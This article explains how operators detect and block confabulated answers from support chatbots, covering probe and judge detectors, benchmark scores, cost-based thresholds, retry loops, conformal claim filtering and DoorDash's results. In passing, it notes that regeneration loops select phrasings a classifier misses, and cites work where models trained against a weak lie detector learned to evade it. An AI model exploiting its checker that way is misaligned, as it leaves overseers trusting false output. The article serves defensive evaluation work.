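On a data-centre graphics processor, the check took 60 milliseconds with a 3-billion-parameter observer and 198 milliseconds with a 14-billion-parameter one. The probe's AUROC fell by between 0.02 and 0.16 when the team accidentally loaded an observer at a different numerical precision from the one used in training.

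To test the probe on unfamiliar models, the team left out each of the six answer-writing models in turn, retrained the probe, and tested it on the omitted model's answers. In the strictest version, which also removed the test prompts from training, AUROC fell by 0.003 on average. The change for individual models ranged from a fall of 0.018 to a gain of 0.013, so the paper's figure of about 0.02 is a rough upper limit on the loss. All six models date from 2023, so the result may not extend to current ones.

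The team also asked each observer directly whether any part of the answer was unsupported. These verdicts had AUROCs of 0.418 to 0.728, compared with 0.879 to 0.894 for the probes. Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information missing from the model's stated verdict. That may be right, but the probes were trained on thousands of labelled answers from the same dataset, while the observers got a single untuned prompt with no examples. Training the observers too would make the comparison fairer.

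If an assistant's weights are open, a probe can check the assistant's output as it is being written. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the model itself to flag invented names, dates and citations token by token. These probes need no reference documents when they run, because the researchers used web searches to label the training data. However, they target entities, so they may miss the rules and excuses that make up much of what a support bot invents.

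### Errors that the checks let through

If the search retrieves last year's returns page, that page supports the false "60 days", so an entailment model, a token-level classifier, a judge and an observer probe should all pass it. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), who work for FlowX.AI, a company that sells AI software to businesses, make the same point about judges in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*. They recommend several independent layers of checks, including plain text matching without a language model.

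Text matching would not help here either, because the old page does contain "60 days". Răduță and colleagues say the share of errors that escape is the product of the shares that each layer misses. Two checks that each miss 10% of errors would then let through 1%. This holds only if the checks fail independently, and two checks that read the same outdated page will miss the same error. The results in their insurance example are illustrative, not measured.

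A detector needs the tool records to check claims about the assistant's own actions, such as "I've emailed you a return label". HaluGate treats tool results as reference documents, so it can check this claim, but only if the software passes on the raw result of the email tool. When no tool has run, HaluGate can mark the answer as unverified but can't test it.

A detector that reads sentences separately can also miss the context they depend on. For example, "That applies to sale items too" can't be checked without the sentence before it. An answer can also mislead even if every sentence is supported, for example if it gives the 30-day period but leaves out that the customer's shoes were a final sale. None of the five designs checks for missing information.

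### Scores on two benchmarks

RAGTruth is the usual benchmark for answers based on supplied documents. It contains nearly 18,000 answers from six models, in which people marked the unsupported words. Rathmayr and colleagues ran several detectors on its 2,700 test answers, 34.9% of which contain something unsupported:

| Detector | Design | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (770 million parameters) | Entailment | 0.663 | 0.577 |
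| Qwen2.5 3B, prompted | Judge | 0.661 | 0.239 |
| LettuceDetect-large | Token-level | 0.864 | 0.792 |
| Grounding Probe, 14B observer | Hidden states | 0.894 | 0.763 |
| Weighted average of the last two | Combined | 0.924 | 0.820 |

LettuceDetect, which inspired HaluGate's detector, does much better here than HaluGate's 59%, partly because its task is easier. It only has to decide whether an answer contains anything unsupported, so finding one wrong word in a false sentence is enough. Other teams have published F1 scores of up to 0.839 on this benchmark.

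The combined detector's gain suggests that its two parts make different mistakes. On summaries, the probe reached 0.838 and LettuceDetect 0.746. Sending only uncertain answers to the probe took less compute but gave a lower F1 than LettuceDetect alone.

This ranking does not compare the designs on equal terms, because LettuceDetect and the probe had trained on other answers from RAGTruth, while MiniCheck and the judge had not. Mixing answers from six models also raises the scores, because some of those models confabulate much more than others and a detector scores higher by recognising their style. The probe's AUROC was 0.894 on the mixture but averaged 0.857 when the team scored each model's answers separately. On the two models that confabulated in only about 10% of answers, the probe's F1 at the standard threshold was about 0.40.

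Detectors lose accuracy on unfamiliar material. Without retraining, the probes scored between 0.837 and 0.943 on HaluEval's questions and answers, but only 0.682 to 0.804 on its dialogues and 0.643 to 0.704 on its summaries. RAGTruth contains no dialogue, though a support bot's output is almost entirely dialogue. The classifier at OCBC also did much better on the public data than on the bank's own documents.

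A newer benchmark gives lower scores. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, with fresh answers from open-weight models. The ranges below are AUROC across four of those models:

| Detector | Question answering | RAGTruth prompts | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states its own confidence | 0.62–0.68 | 0.60–0.68 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Perplexity | 0.67–0.76 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.54–0.64 |
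| Semantic entropy | 0.59–0.66 | 0.51–0.61 | 0.52–0.56 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.63–0.74 | 0.61–0.71 | 0.59–0.70 |
| SAPLMA, a trained probe | 0.74–0.81 | 0.70–0.78 | 0.57–0.67 |

Perplexity measures how improbable a model's words were under its own predicted probabilities. SelfCheckGPT samples several answers, as semantic entropy does, and checks whether they support the original one. These RAGTruth figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones because Li and colleagues used only RAGTruth's prompts and generated new answers.

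No detector scored above 0.70 on news summaries for any of the four models. Detectors did better on tool calls, where SAPLMA scored between 0.86 and 0.93, but this test measured whether the model called the right tool correctly, not whether it described the result honestly. SAPLMA was also trained on part of each dataset it was tested on, so its scores reflect performance on familiar material.

Semantic entropy did much worse here than in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues used newer models, five samples instead of ten, and different questions, some of them multiple-choice, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences. The perplexity scores also call for some caution, because in five of 16 places in the results for the two Qwen models, perplexity and another detector have the same score to two decimals, which looks like a processing or copying error.

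### Labels that distort the scores

A detector's score depends on which answers the researchers labelled as false. Some researchers save effort by counting the words each answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "Unworn goods may be returned within 30 days", the wrong answer "Unworn goods may be returned within 60 days" shares seven of its eight words and would probably count as correct. The correct answer "You've got thirty days if you haven't worn them" shares only one and would count as false.

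Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, showed that labels of this kind often disagree with human judgement, and that several established detectors score much worse when a language model assigns the labels by meaning. They also found that the length of an answer can predict errors about as well as some sophisticated detectors. Length also predicts errors in RAGTruth, even though its labels come from humans. Ranking its test answers by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.664, level with MiniCheck. The probe's result falls only from 0.894 to 0.881 when the comparison is limited to answers of similar length, so length explains little of it.

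Human annotators also make mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test answers contain a false statement and the annotators overlook 20 of them. A perfect detector would flag all 100, but the benchmark would count 20 of those flags as false alarms, giving the detector a precision of 80% and an F1 of 0.89. A detector trained on the same annotators' work could score higher by learning to miss the same kinds of statements. Rathmayr and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, since their training and test data follow the same annotation rules.

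Replacing the annotators with a model can also introduce labeling errors. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label every answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and left the abstentions out of the scores. If GPT-4o-mini labels a plausible falsehood as correct, a detector that flags it gets a lower score.

Rankings published by companies that sell detectors need even more caution. Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* ranks the company's own detector first with a score of 0.766, ahead of Bespoke Labs' MiniCheck at 0.752, Microsoft's at 0.648, Vectara's at 0.632 and Google's at 0.496. The small lead over MiniCheck could easily disappear on other data. Versions of MiniCheck had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 on OCBC's documents, while the version that Rathmayr and colleagues tested on RAGTruth had 0.66.

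Poey and colleagues advise choosing a detector by its measured performance in the intended use. For the shop, that means testing two or three detectors on the same few hundred traces, which staff have labelled against the policy in force at the time. The traces should include failed lookups, outdated pages and claims about completed actions, because public benchmarks contain few of these.

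## Blocking outputs in live use

A detector only produces a score, and the operator has to decide what the software does with it. In the answer about the shoes, "60 days" is false and the claims about the receipt and the refund are true. The shop has six options:

| Action | What the customer sees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver | The whole answer | The shop has to honour the 60 days or take it back |
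| Add a warning | The whole answer, with a request to check the returns page | The customer may not check |
| Remove the claim | "You'll need the receipt. We'll refund the card you paid with." | The customer asked about the deadline and doesn't get it |
| Regenerate | A new answer, after a wait | The new answer may contain the same error |
| Abstain | "I can't confirm the return period right now." | The question stays open |
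| Send to a person | A reply from staff | It takes staff time, and the customer waits |

The software can combine these options, for example by regenerating the answer once and then sending the customer to a person. If it puts the same warning under every answer, customers can't tell which answers to doubt. If it declines to answer and gives a reason, that reason also has to be true.

### What a mistake costs

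The right threshold depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let p be the probability that an answer is confabulated. Let L be what the shop loses by delivering a confabulated answer instead of blocking it, and B what it loses by blocking a sound one. On average, delivering the answer loses pL and blocking it loses (1 − p)B, so the shop should block when

pL > (1 − p)B

which rearranges to

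p > B / (L + B)

Suppose a false promise about returns costs the shop $45 in refunds and complaints, and blocking a correct answer costs $5 in staff time and annoyance. The shop should block any answer about returns with more than a 10% chance of being false. If a wrong delivery fee costs only $5, the threshold for answers about delivery is 50%. A single threshold for both topics would block too many answers about delivery, too few about returns, or both.

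A detector's score is rarely the actual probability that an answer is confabulated. To convert a score of 0.7 into a probability, for example, staff can check what share of labelled traces with scores around 0.7 were confabulated. For its ready-made judge, OpenAI suggests starting with a threshold of 0.7, raising it to 0.8 or 0.9 to avoid borderline flags, or lowering it to 0.6 to catch subtler errors. If those scores were true probabilities, a threshold of 0.7 would suit an operator that loses more than twice as much by blocking a sound answer as by delivering a false one, which is the case for few support desks.

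The labels need as much care as the threshold. OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails*, a tutorial about a support bot, uses GPT-4o to write most of the policies, test conversations and labels. In one conversation, the policy is to offer "a small token of appreciation" if possible, such as a discount. The bot promises 10% off the next purchase, and GPT-4o labels the answer accurate. Many shops would call that an invented promise, and a guardrail with a threshold tuned on such labels would let it through.

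### Most blocked answers may be sound

The same cost rule shows whether a yes-or-no classifier is worth running. Blocking everything it flags pays only if its precision is above B / (L + B), and precision depends heavily on the base rate. With a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, a classifier would do the following to 10,000 answers:

| Base rate | Confabulated answers blocked | Sound answers blocked | Precision |
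|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 of 5,000 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 of 1,000 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.32% | 29 of 32 | 498 | 5.5% |

The lowest rate is roughly the share of GPT-5.4's ChatGPT turns that Williams and colleagues' grader flagged for fabricated facts. At that rate, blocking is worthwhile only if a false answer does more than 17 times as much harm as blocking a sound one.

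At the shop's ratio of nine to one, the filter is worthwhile at a base rate of 1%, because it saves 90 × $45 = $4,050 a month and costs 495 × $5 = $2,475. After staff correct the returns answer at its source, only 40 confabulations a month remain, and the filter saves 36 × $45 = $1,620 but costs $2,490. The shop would do better to raise the threshold or to check only the topics where a mistake is expensive.

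OpenAI's published test of its judge used a base rate of 50%. Of 300 statements, 150 were clearly contradicted or completely unsupported by a set of 15 financial filings from Microsoft, Oracle and Ford. The other 150 were supported or contained nothing to check. The results for the four models were:

| Model acting as judge | AUROC | Precision at 90% recall | Median delay | Delay exceeded in 5% of checks |
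|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.854 | 69% | 34 s | 526 s |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.934 | 81% | 23 s | 59 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.870 | 79% | 7 s | 33 s |
| GPT-4.1 mini (default) | 0.876 | 79% | 7 s | 43 s |

With equal numbers of true and false statements, a precision of 79% at 90% recall implies a false alarm rate of about 24%. On the shop's traffic, a judge with those error rates would block about 2,400 sound answers a month to catch 90 confabulated ones, and its precision would be under 4%. The shop's actual precision could be higher, because many support messages contain nothing to check, or lower, because OpenAI wrote the false statements to be clearly false.

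GPT-5, the model in one of OpenAI's example configurations, had the lowest AUROC of the four models and was the slowest. All four are now old, so an operator should repeat the comparison with current ones. GPT-4.1 mini's AUROC fell from 0.914 with 1 megabyte of documents to 0.802 with 105 megabytes, which OpenAI attributes partly to searches that return irrelevant text. The shop should therefore check answers about returns against only its returns policy.

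### Checking twice, and the delay

A second check on flagged answers can greatly raise precision. Suppose the shop passes the 527 answers flagged at a base rate of 0.32% to another classifier with the same error rates, whose errors are independent of the first's. The second classifier would flag about 26 confabulated answers and 25 sound ones, so precision would rise from 5.5% to 51%. Recall would fall from 90% to 81%, because an answer must fail both checks before the software blocks it. The second classifier can be slow, since it checks only about one answer in 19.

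DoorDash, a US delivery company, built a version of this design for the assistant that supports its delivery workers, known as Dashers. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* that the company first tried a single, more sophisticated guardrail model but found it too slow and expensive. The replacement starts with a cheap check of how similar the answer is to passages in the company's help articles. If the answer isn't similar enough, a language model checks whether the articles support it and whether it fits the conversation and complies with company policy.

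One weakness of this arrangement is that an answer that passes the similarity check never reaches the language model. "You can return unworn shoes within 60 days" is very similar to a policy that allows 30. The similarity check should catch off-topic answers more reliably than a wrong number in an otherwise accurate sentence. An operator could add a rule that sends every answer containing a number, date or price to the language model.

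DoorDash also uses two layers to screen chat messages for abuse. InfoQ (2026) reports that the first layer responds in under 300 milliseconds and that flagged messages can take up to three seconds. Those delays would be tolerable in a support chat. OpenAI's judge typically took seven seconds or more, and with GPT-5, one check in 20 took almost nine minutes. OpenAI found that leaving out the judge's written explanation cut the median delay by 40% on average without hurting detection. Without the explanation, staff lose a useful clue when reviewing blocked answers, though they can still generate one later from the log.

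Delay matters more when the assistant streams its answer, showing each word as the model writes it. The software can hold back the whole answer until the check finishes, which gives up the benefit of streaming. It can hold back one sentence at a time, as OCBC's does. Or it can stream without waiting and retract the answer if the check fails, but by then the customer may have read "60 days" and closed the window. Checking by sentence is a reasonable compromise, but it misses errors that only show in the answer as a whole. OpenAI's tutorial advises checking both the sentences and the whole response. By the time the whole response can be checked, a streamed chat has already shown all but the last sentence, so the software needs a way to send a correction.

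### Regenerating until an answer passes

Trying again is attractive because the customer still gets an answer, and it works well against sporadic errors. Let q be the share of drafts that are false, r the classifier's recall and f its false alarm rate. If the software keeps redrafting until one draft passes, the share of delivered answers that are false is

q(1 − r) / (q(1 − r) + (1 − q)(1 − f))

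If q is 1%, r is 80% and f is 5%, this comes to 0.2%, a fifth of the original rate, and every customer gets a reply.

Against systematic confabulation, the same loop makes things worse. Suppose an expired offer in the conversation leads the model to write "60 days" in every draft. Then q is 1, and the formula gives 100%, since the software goes on until the classifier misses a false draft. A limit on the number of attempts helps only partly. If the classifier misses each false draft with a probability of 20%, independently, the chance that one gets through within five attempts is

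1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

With a single attempt followed by abstention, the chance that a customer gets a false promise is 20%. The four extra attempts more than triple the number of customers who get one.

The 67% figure holds only if the classifier's misses are independent. If the drafts are almost identical, the classifier will tend to give them all the same verdict, so the true figure would be nearer 20% and the extra drafts would achieve nothing. If the wording varies, the loop selects phrasings the classifier misses. Cundy and Gleave saw a similar selection effect when they trained models against a weak lie detector.

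A second attempt makes more sense if something has changed since the first. The software could repeat the policy lookup, remove the old offer, or tell the model which claim failed and why. If the second draft also fails, the cause is probably in the input, and the software should stop and hand the conversation to a person. Jia and colleagues note that repeated drafting and checking adds delay, and suggest sending problem cases to human agents, which is affordable while such cases are few.

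### GSAR

Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, proposes a rule for choosing between a cheap retry and an expensive one. Kamelhar works at Oracle, and the intended use is a group of AI agents that investigate computer failures and write a report. A judge model sorts the report's claims into grounded (G), ungrounded (U), contradicted (X) and complementary (K), which means a valid alternative view that conflicts with nothing else. Each claim has a weight between 0 and 1 according to its evidence. A claim that matches a tool's output counts for more than one the model inferred. Writing W for the total weight of a group, the score is

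S = (W(G) + W(K)) / (W(G) + W(U) + ρW(X) + W(K))

where ρ, set to 0.5 in the tests, controls how much contradicted claims count. At 0.80 or above, the software delivers the report. From 0.65 up to 0.80 it regenerates, rewriting the report from the same evidence, at the cost of one model call. Below 0.65 it replans, sending the agents to gather evidence again, which typically costs ten to a hundred times as much. Kamelhar recommends a limit of two or three replans, after which the software delivers the report with a visible notice that it is unreliable.

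The distinction would help the shop choose a fix. Rewriting may be enough if the assistant has the current policy but misquotes it, whereas a failed lookup needs to be repeated.

But under the scoring rule, the software would deliver the shop's false answer. With equal weights, two grounded claims and one contradicted claim give S = 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.80, which just reaches the threshold. If the policy gave no return period, "60 days" would be ungrounded rather than contradicted, S would be about 0.67, and the software would regenerate the answer. When ρ is below 1, a claim that the evidence contradicts lowers the score less than a claim that the evidence doesn't address. A shop that adopted this design should add a rule that blocks any answer containing a contradicted claim.

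Kamelhar tested GSAR on claims from FEVER, a public fact-checking dataset. In the harder version of the test, a model wrote a short summary about each claim, under instructions to include at least one unsupported inference and one confident overreach. The decisions on 200 summaries were:

| Judge | Deliver | Regenerate | Replan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 135 | 52 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 65 | 56 |
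| Claude Sonnet | 49 | 71 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 84 | 92 |

With the same thresholds, the share of outputs delivered ranged from 12% to 68% depending on the judge, so an operator that changes its judge has to set the thresholds again.

The middle option avoided between 283 and 455 replans per 1,000 summaries, depending on the judge. This saves work only if rewriting repairs the summaries. The experiment can't show whether it does, because the test software simulated the rewriting and the new searches.

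The delivery decisions also look unreliable. Kamelhar had Opus 4.7 grade 50 of the summaries that GPT-5.4 had judged, chosen to cover the range of scores. Opus gave 49 of them 3 or less out of 5. Its grades had a slightly negative correlation with the GSAR score (−0.24, 95% confidence interval −0.49 to 0.02), and the two agreed on whether to deliver in 48% of cases. On single claims the correlation was 0.53, but it fell to 0.25 when Kamelhar reworded the grader's instructions. No people graded these samples, so we don't know which model they would agree with more.

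Simpler detectors caught more of the contradictions than GSAR did. HHEM, a small Vectara classifier trained on FEVER, caught all the false claims in a sample of 200, and RAGAS caught 63%. GSAR, with the same GPT-5.4 as judge, placed 24% in its contradicted group. Kamelhar points out that GSAR puts some false claims in its ungrounded group, which this measure does not count. GSAR's contribution is the choice of action, and an operator could base that choice on a better detector.

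### When the check itself breaks

A classifier can time out, lose its connection or return text that the software can't read. The operator has to choose in advance whether the system then sends the language model's answer unchecked ("failing open") or withholds it ("failing closed").

OpenAI's judge fails open when its own output is unreadable. It reports the answer as not flagged, with a confidence of 0, and puts an error message in a separate field. If the log keeps only the verdict, a check that hit an error looks the same as a pass. GSAR treats the same fault as an abstention by the judge, which triggers a replan.

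The shop could fail closed on answers about returns and refunds and fail open on greetings. It also needs a plan for a long outage, because it handles more than 300 answers a day and sending them all to staff would soon create a queue. For the most common questions, the software could show the text of the policy page instead.

Such faults can be hard to notice. In Kamelhar's larger experiment, four test runs lost access to the judge and silently switched to a simple rule-based substitute, which made the results look like agreement between different judges. Kamelhar noticed the fault because supposedly independent judges had sorted the claims in exactly the same pattern. Operators should count how often the software uses a fallback, and run a known false answer through the live check about once an hour to confirm that the check still flags it.

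### Removing claims with a statistical guarantee

The software can remove doubtful claims from an answer and deliver the rest, instead of blocking the whole answer. In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto applied conformal prediction, a statistical technique, to language models' claims. It can be used to choose how doubtful a claim must be to be removed, so that most of the trimmed answers contain nothing unsupported.

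The software gives each claim a support score, where a higher score means better support. Staff label the claims in n past answers. For each answer they record the highest score of any unsupported claim, or 0 if every claim is supported. They sort these n values from lowest to highest and take the one in position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the share of failures they will tolerate. The software then keeps only claims that score above that value.

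This works because, if the new answer comes from the same source as the old ones, its highest unsupported score is equally likely to rank in any of n + 1 positions among theirs. The software removes every unsupported claim if that score falls at or below the cut-off. The chance of this is at least k / (n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This holds regardless of how good the scores are.

The smaller experiments in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) use 30 calibration examples, for targets from 80% to 95%. For a 90% target, the cut-off is the 28th-lowest value (k = 28), since 28/31 is just over 90%. For 95%, k is 30, so the cut-off is the highest value in the set. A 99% target would need a 31st value, which doesn't exist, so the software would have to remove every claim. Rounding matters most with small samples. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation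 Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) applies a similar rule to citations. With 25 calibration examples and a target of 90%, the conformal threshold achieved 92%, while a threshold taken directly from the data achieved 85%. By about 200 examples, the difference had disappeared.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.60 and, in the shoe answer, the "60 days" claim scores 0.35, the receipt claim 0.92 and the refund claim 0.88. The "60 days" claim is removed, so the customer reads only about the receipt and the refund. The guarantee holds, but the customer's question goes unanswered. A poor detector satisfies the guarantee by removing many claims, and an empty answer always satisfies it. Operators should therefore check how many true claims remain as well as how many false ones are removed.

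The guarantee is also an average over all traffic. If 5% of the shop's questions concern returns, the assistant could get every one of them wrong and still meet a 95% target. Systematic confabulation is concentrated in this way, so the shop would need to calibrate separately for returns. The guarantee covers only whether the supplied evidence supports the answer. As *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns, a retrieval failure undermines the guarantee's premise, and a stricter threshold can't make up for an unreliable scorer.

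The assumption that new traffic resembles the calibration data is the one most likely to fail in live use. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested claim filtering calibrated on claims from an earlier study instead of the model under test, and concluded that the method does not withstand such a shift. Changing the model's settings can also be enough to break the assumption. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examined eight models on tasks where the conformal method outputs a set of candidate answers that should contain the right one. On one dataset, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when calibration and live use had the same temperature and numerical precision. When calibration used other settings, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst choice of settings gave 50.8%. On an easier dataset,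 the average fell only from 91.2% to 82.7%.

Drift can also make a filter too strict. *Green SARC* (2026) uses conformal bounds to forecast what AI agents will cost to run. It calibrated the bounds on short conversations and then applied them to long ones. The bounds held 98.8% of the time against a target of 90%, so the system rejected work needlessly. A version that adjusts its threshold after each result brought the figure down to 90.0%. This suits cost forecasts because the true cost is known once the bill arrives. An operator seldom learns whether a delivered answer was false, so it would have to keep labelling a random sample of answers to adjust a filter this way.

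Recalibrating on examples from live use restored the guarantee in the citation study, and more citations then went to human review. The shop should recalibrate the same way after any change to the model, its settings, the prompt or the policy documents. It should also use realistic errors for calibration, because a threshold set on crude mistakes won't be reliable for subtle ones.

### Results from live systems

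DoorDash published the most striking figures for blocking. Jia and colleagues write that the guardrail reduced "overall hallucinations by 90%" and potentially severe compliance issues by 99%, in a system that helps thousands of Dashers a day. The company measured this itself, and their post doesn't say what it compared, over what period, how many conversations it examined or who judged them. The post also describes improvements to the help articles, the search and the prompts, but doesn't separate their effects from the guardrail's.

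If the guardrail alone achieved the 90%, it must have caught at least nine in ten hallucinations. The similarity check must have caught at least that share too, because every answer goes through it first. That would be impressive for so simple a check, and a reader would want to see its recall before relying on it. The post also gives no count of sound answers that the guardrail withheld or sent to human agents.

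A later DoorDash project reported the same percentage reduction in hallucinations without blocking any outputs. Warne, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale*, report that reviewers of early launches found the support chatbot misreading data fields and suggesting policies that did not exist. The team suspected that the raw event logs in the context were distracting the model, and replaced them with a structured summary of the case. To test each version, one model played the customer and another judged whether the chatbot had hallucinated. Hallucinations fell by 90% in these simulations, and the team writes that the result "carried over into production".

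The simulated figure has a clearer baseline, the chatbot before the change. But the team built the test scenarios from known failures and tried dozens of designs against them, so some of the improvement may be specific to those scenarios. The live result is harder to assess because it has no comparison group. DoorDash releases changes through an A/B test, which gives the old version to some users and the new one to others, and runs the same graders on live traffic. That test could supply the comparison, but the post includes no figures from it. Gong and Bamba (2026) say in *Inside DoorDash’s one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots* that until recently the company would give a change to a small share of users, often 1%, and read their transcripts by hand to decide whether it was safe.

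None of the studies or company accounts cited here, including OCBC's, reports a randomised test of whether blocking reduces how many false answers customers receive. Companies may well have run such tests without publishing them.

An operator could run this kind of test without much difficulty. The shop could randomly assign customers to two groups and run the classifier on both. The software would withhold flagged answers in one group, and in the other it would record the verdicts but deliver every answer. Staff would then label a random sample from each group without knowing which was which, and count the false answers delivered and the sound ones withheld.

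If the filter really cut delivered confabulations from 1% to 0.1%, about 1,100 labelled answers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a cut from 1% to 0.5% with the same probability would take about 4,700 in each group, which is nearly all of the shop's traffic for a month.
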